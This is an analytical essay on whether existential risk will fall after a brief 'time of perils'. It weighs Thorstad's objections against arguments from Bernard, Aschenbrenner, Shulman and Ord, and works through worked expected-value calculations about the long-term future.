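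Slower progress could also lengthen the period of high danger, but this effect is smaller than it may seem because N counts centuries. Forecasts of full automation in 2027 and in 2040 both allow the period to end this century. If slower growth delayed a friendly superintelligence until the next century, the gain would fall from 200v to 160v, and a delay of nine centuries would reduce it to 27v. The loss would be much bigger if AI stopped improving before it could deal with the other dangers. If a risk of 1 percent a century remained, the gain would be 2v even if the period of high danger ended on schedule.

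Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists eighteen assumptions that the argument from friendly AI may need. Several concern what the AI must do after its makers have built it safely:

- It has to be able to deal with every other existential risk, including wars between great powers.
- It has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI later.
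- Its goals must not drift over thousands of generations of successors.
- Nobody with bad intentions can ever gain control of it.
- No danger that people have not yet thought of can defeat it.

Bernard also points out that if developers have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, the AI may be less able to protect people from other dangers.

The argument also depends on the future being good for people and not too bad for animals, which people might take to other planets. The future may also have to include huge numbers of conscious digital minds with good lives. Finally, the argument depends on a moral theory that adds up the value of all lives and hardly discounts future ones.

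If all eighteen assumptions were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about four in a million. Bernard warns against taking such figures seriously, because some of the assumptions may be unnecessary and many are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI that could prevent engineered pandemics could probably also stop a rival AI. Even so, Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give the whole story a low probability.

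### How the growth objections affect the present risk

Doubts about the singularity also affect estimates of how dangerous this century is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad lists three estimates of the risk from AI: MacAskill's 3 percent, Ord's 10 percent by 2100, and a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from the participants in the 2008 conference. He writes that these figures lack a firm scientific basis to the extent that they rest on considerations like those in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument.

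The condition matters because an estimate of 5 percent could rest on reasons that Thorstad's growth objections do not address. Carlsmith, for example, reached a similar figure without assuming an intelligence explosion.

Lowering the estimate of existential risk does not necessarily rescue the astronomical value thesis. Ord's one in six included about 10 percent from AI and about 3 percent each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers that people create. If AI posed no danger, the remaining risk would still be about 7 percent a century. At that constant rate, the future would be worth about twelve and a half centuries, and there would be no friendly superintelligence to end the danger.

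### Other reasons to expect safety

If AI does not end the danger, something else must end it for the dangerous period to be brief. Thorstad examines three other arguments for a time of perils and finds them all too weak. He is doubtful in general because people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. The same reasoning therefore suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage the technology within a few centuries.

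Sagan's own answer was wisdom, an idea Ord develops by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may grow up and acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity should become so much wiser, or how that would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. On unity, he argues that a world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population. It might therefore care up to twenty times as much about existential risk, which is still far short of what the argument needs. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

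The calculation about unity leaves out that a united world would have fewer reasons to create the danger, in addition to caring more about it. Countries build dangerous weapons largely out of fear of each other, so unity could reduce the risk by more than a factor of twenty. But it would not stop a small group from releasing a disease, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that unity is coming soon.

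A more precise argument comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Rich societies tend to care more about safety, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and they have more to lose. Some economists think that pollution therefore rises as a country develops and then falls. Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could follow the same path. In his model the risk at time t is

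δ_t = δ C_t^ε H_t^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, risk depends on the ratio of consumption to safety. It stays the same when both double, and it falls 2,000-fold only if safety output grows 2,000 times as much as consumption. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, a society that divides its resources in the best way would shift enough work into safety for the risk to fall towards zero, leaving a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

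Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for a time of perils, but objects that its model treats consumption as the cause of the risk. That fits climate change, but the largest risks on most lists, AI and engineered diseases, grow with technology. Technology is used to produce both consumer goods and safety, so Aschenbrenner's proofs may not hold if technology is the cause of the risk. Safety research can also be dangerous in itself. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could steer one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system now would be a mistake.

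The other objection is that real societies don't divide their resources in the best way. Each country would like the others to pay for the world's safety, and politicians facing an election in a few years gain little by protecting people in the distant future. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that societies may not divide resources in the best way.

The last of the three arguments is that space settlement would reduce existential risk, because a catastrophe that destroys one planet might spare the others. Settlement would help a great deal against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand over the next century. He puts the risk from climate change, which settlement might also reduce, at one in a thousand. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold off an AI able to conquer the Earth, or that people who could infect everyone on Earth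 could not spread the disease to another planet.

Colonies would be more useful against accidents than Thorstad's examples suggest. A disease that escaped from a laboratory might kill many people before it reached Mars, giving the colony there time to close its ports. Settlements around distant stars would be safer still, since no signal or ship can travel faster than light, but humanity probably won't build them for many millennia. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of surviving twenty centuries to build them.

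In 2022 Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", but in the later version of the paper he called the arguments for it inconclusive. The more cautious conclusion is justified, because weak arguments for a hypothesis do not make it false, and Thorstad had not examined the argument from AI.

### Reaching safety without a singularity

The researcher Carl Shulman disagrees with Thorstad about how hard it is to make civilization safe. In a 2022 comment quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the time of perils, he argues that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the cold and darkness after it, and local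 manufacturing would make it easier to rebuild. Space settlements would add protection. Aligned AI would block hostile AI, and AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Only the last two items on Shulman's list require advanced AI, and neither clearly requires an intelligence explosion. Shulman also allows for the danger lasting several centuries. If it lasted five centuries and the risk then fell to 0.01 percent per century, the gain would be 82v. That is less than half the gain if the danger lasted one century, but more than 800 times the gain if it never ended.

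Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state. If so, he writes, humanity's life expectancy is "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%", or the same order of magnitude. For example, a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years gives an average of at least 500 million years, which is much closer to a billion than to a few thousand.

Shulman's list answers Thorstad's complaint that the other arguments deal only with minor risks, because it covers engineered diseases. It gives less reason to think that defenses will stay ahead of attacks. Bernard notes that the technology for spreading diseases might advance faster than the technology for stopping them, and that strict monitoring might then be the only solution. People might refuse to accept such monitoring. The list shows how each known danger could become rare, but not that new ones won't replace them.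 There is still a substantial chance of lasting safety, but Shulman's 50 percent looks optimistic.

### Whether AI is a one-time danger

The assumption of constant risk fits nuclear war, which could happen in any year that the weapons exist, better than it fits superintelligence. The transition to superintelligence may happen only once, and people who survive it may never face the same danger again. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this objection to Thorstad and adds that superintelligence may be impossible, in which case the danger will never appear.

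The objection is right about AI, but it supports the astronomical value thesis less than it seems to, because surviving one dangerous transition is not worth much if the other dangers remain. On Ord's figures, the risk is 10 percent from AI and about 7 percent from everything else. Cutting this century's AI risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.06v if the whole one-in-six risk returned every century, and about 0.13v if the AI risk came only once but the other risks continued for ever. It would be worth about 93v if the other risks also fell to 0.01 percent per century after this one.

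The claim that AI is a one-time danger also loses some support without a singularity. In an intelligence explosion, people would face a single leap from ordinary machines to overwhelmingly powerful ones. If AI improves gradually over many decades, they may face a series of new systems, each with abilities and faults that nobody has dealt with before. The series would presumably end when AI reached a limit, but it could prolong the danger and give people more chances both to fail and to learn.

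*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers a stronger argument about uncertainty. Nicholas Stern's well-known review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction, which gives humanity about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at most a tenth of that. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Nobody knows the risk a thousand years from now, so using one best guess for every century makes a long future look far less likely than it is.

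### Whether lasting danger is a better guess

Thorstad thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if the time of perils hypothesis were true. The hypothesis requires existential risk to rise sharply, soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever, and few quantities in nature behave that way. Without strong evidence, he would give such a pattern a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

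But anyone who thinks the risk is high now has to accept some surprising pattern. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and they would almost certainly have died out if the risk had been 20 percent a century throughout. The risk must have been low for most of history, so a high risk today is itself a sudden change. It could now stay high, keep rising, fall, or fluctuate. A constant risk of 20 percent for thousands of years would also be odd. By comparison, people who catch a dangerous disease usually either die or recover, and after recovery their risk of dying often returns to about its old level.

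This comparison makes it hard to defend a probability of one in a million, but it does not make a short period of danger likely. Only some of the possible paths lead quickly and permanently to a very low risk, and if big changes in risk are rare, the present danger may last a long time. The comparison also favours a return to the old level of risk over a fall far below it. A return to Ord's natural risk of 0.01 percent would give the 160v or 200v in the table. Much larger values would require humanity to become safer than it has ever been.

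The danger could also come back. Suppose the risk fell to 0.01 percent after two centuries but rose to 20 percent again in every hundredth century. Cutting today's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 8v, compared with 160v if the risk stayed at 0.01 percent. Thorstad argues that people who do not rely on superintelligence will find it especially hard to rule out such returns of danger, because people will probably invent more dangerous technologies after today's.

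### If future centuries are worth more

The models so far treat every century as equally valuable, but future centuries might have many more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad recalculates the gain with value growing over time while the risk stays constant. The gain from cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is 0.5v if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number, and about 60v if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth would suit a civilization that expanded through space in every direction at a steady speed.

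Growth in the value of future centuries adds much more to the value of reducing risk when the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.02 percent a century, the same cut is worth about five million v. High risk limits this gain because humanity is unlikely to survive until the most valuable centuries.

If value grows exponentially, the value of the future can become infinite. With a risk of 20 percent a century, this happens when value grows by at least 25 percent a century, which is slow by recent economic standards. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last forever. At 2.1 percent a year, average income would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Wealth also differs from value, since a person a million times richer than another is not a million times better off.

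Rapid but limited growth in value is harder to dismiss. Suppose every century after this one is worth 1,000v, perhaps because people have settled other planets. Then cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 80v, even if the danger never ends. But if it takes twenty centuries to reach 1,000v, the cut is worth about 1.3v. This reply therefore requires value to grow enormously within a few centuries, and advanced AI is the most obvious way for that to happen. The singularity hypothesis supports both a quick end to the danger and a quick rise in value, so rejecting it weakens the reply as well. A large but limited speed-up in technology could still produce much of the growth.

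### Whether a small chance is enough

The strongest reply to Thorstad accepts that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the danger never ends, and a 1 percent chance that it lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent. The value of cutting today's risk by a tenth is

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v = 1.7v

This is seventeen times the value without the hypothesis, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 to 10 percent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. With a 5 percent chance, the total would be about 8v.

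If the later risk is lower still, much smaller chances of such a future are enough. With a two-century danger and a later risk of one in a billion per century, the same cut is worth about 16 million v, so even a one-in-a-million chance of that future contributes about 16v. Thorstad has agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would give astronomical value on many assumptions.

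Thorstad answers that several doubts together can still bring the value down. Suppose someone believes that the best way of reducing existential risk is 10^15 times as good as the best way of helping people alive today. If they give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000, the advantage falls to 10^10. Moral theories that give future people less weight might reduce it another tenfold, and so might the possibility that the future turns out bad. Thorstad suggests that uncertainty about the time of perils alone could reduce the advantage by three to ten orders of magnitude. Together, these doubts may eliminate it even if none does so alone. According to a summary of his later paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, leading models also inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude because they omit morally relevant factors.

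This reasoning is reasonable, but its result depends on how many zeroes the starting number has. An advantage of 10^15 is still 100,000 after losing ten zeroes, while a value of 200v per tenth of the risk falls to 0.2v after losing three. The starting number depends mostly on the later risk, r_l, about which there is hardly any evidence.

A very low later risk should also seem less probable than a moderately low one. A risk of one in a billion per century means an average future of about 100 billion years, several times the present age of the universe. If each tenfold fall in the later risk is ten times less probable than the one before, the lower probability cancels the greater value, and the extreme cases add no more than the moderate ones. If the probability falls more slowly, the expected value depends mostly on the most extreme case people can imagine. Many philosophers call this fanaticism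 and distrust it. Bernard notes that anyone who relies only on the argument from friendly AI must at least be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1 percent.

Averaging the possible levels of risk before calculating the value of reducing it can wrongly favour the longtermist. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20 percent in every century and an even chance that it is 0.01 percent in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in both cases, as it always is when the risk is constant, because the safer world has little risk to remove and the more dangerous world probably has a short future. The mistaken calculation starts from the average risk this century, which is about 10 percent, so cutting it by a tenth adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. It then treats survival as having an even chance of being worth 10,000v, which gives a gain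 of 50v. A small chance of a long future greatly increases the value of reducing risk now only if it is a chance that the risk is high now and will later fall.

The singularity hypothesis mattered so much to the astronomical value thesis because it described exactly such a world. As an invented example, suppose someone gave the hypothesis a probability of 50 percent. If it were true, they thought there was a 40 percent chance that the danger would last two centuries and the risk would then fall to 0.01 percent. If it were false, they gave that outcome a 5 percent chance. The overall chance of a short danger is then 22.5 percent, and cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 36v. If Thorstad's growth objections lower the probability of a singularity to 5 percent, the chance of a short danger falls to about 7 percent and the gain to about 11v. That is less than a third of the original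 gain, but still over a hundred times what the gain would be if the danger never ended.

If they gave other routes to safety only a 0.1 percent chance, the gain would fall from about 32v to about 3v. So without a singularity, how much of the astronomical value thesis survives depends mostly on whether Shulman or Thorstad is right about those routes.

### The value for people alive today

The case for some work on existential risk does not depend on a time of perils. With a population of about eight billion, an action that lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today. He also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

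On this argument, reducing risk is more valuable when people now living are in greater danger, and slow growth in AI weakens the case only to the extent that it makes a catastrophe less likely in their lifetimes. But reducing risk has to compete with other ways of saving lives. If a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 costs $400 million, it saves one life per $5,000 in expectation. Someone who could save lives for less by preventing disease would need to count future generations to prefer the project.
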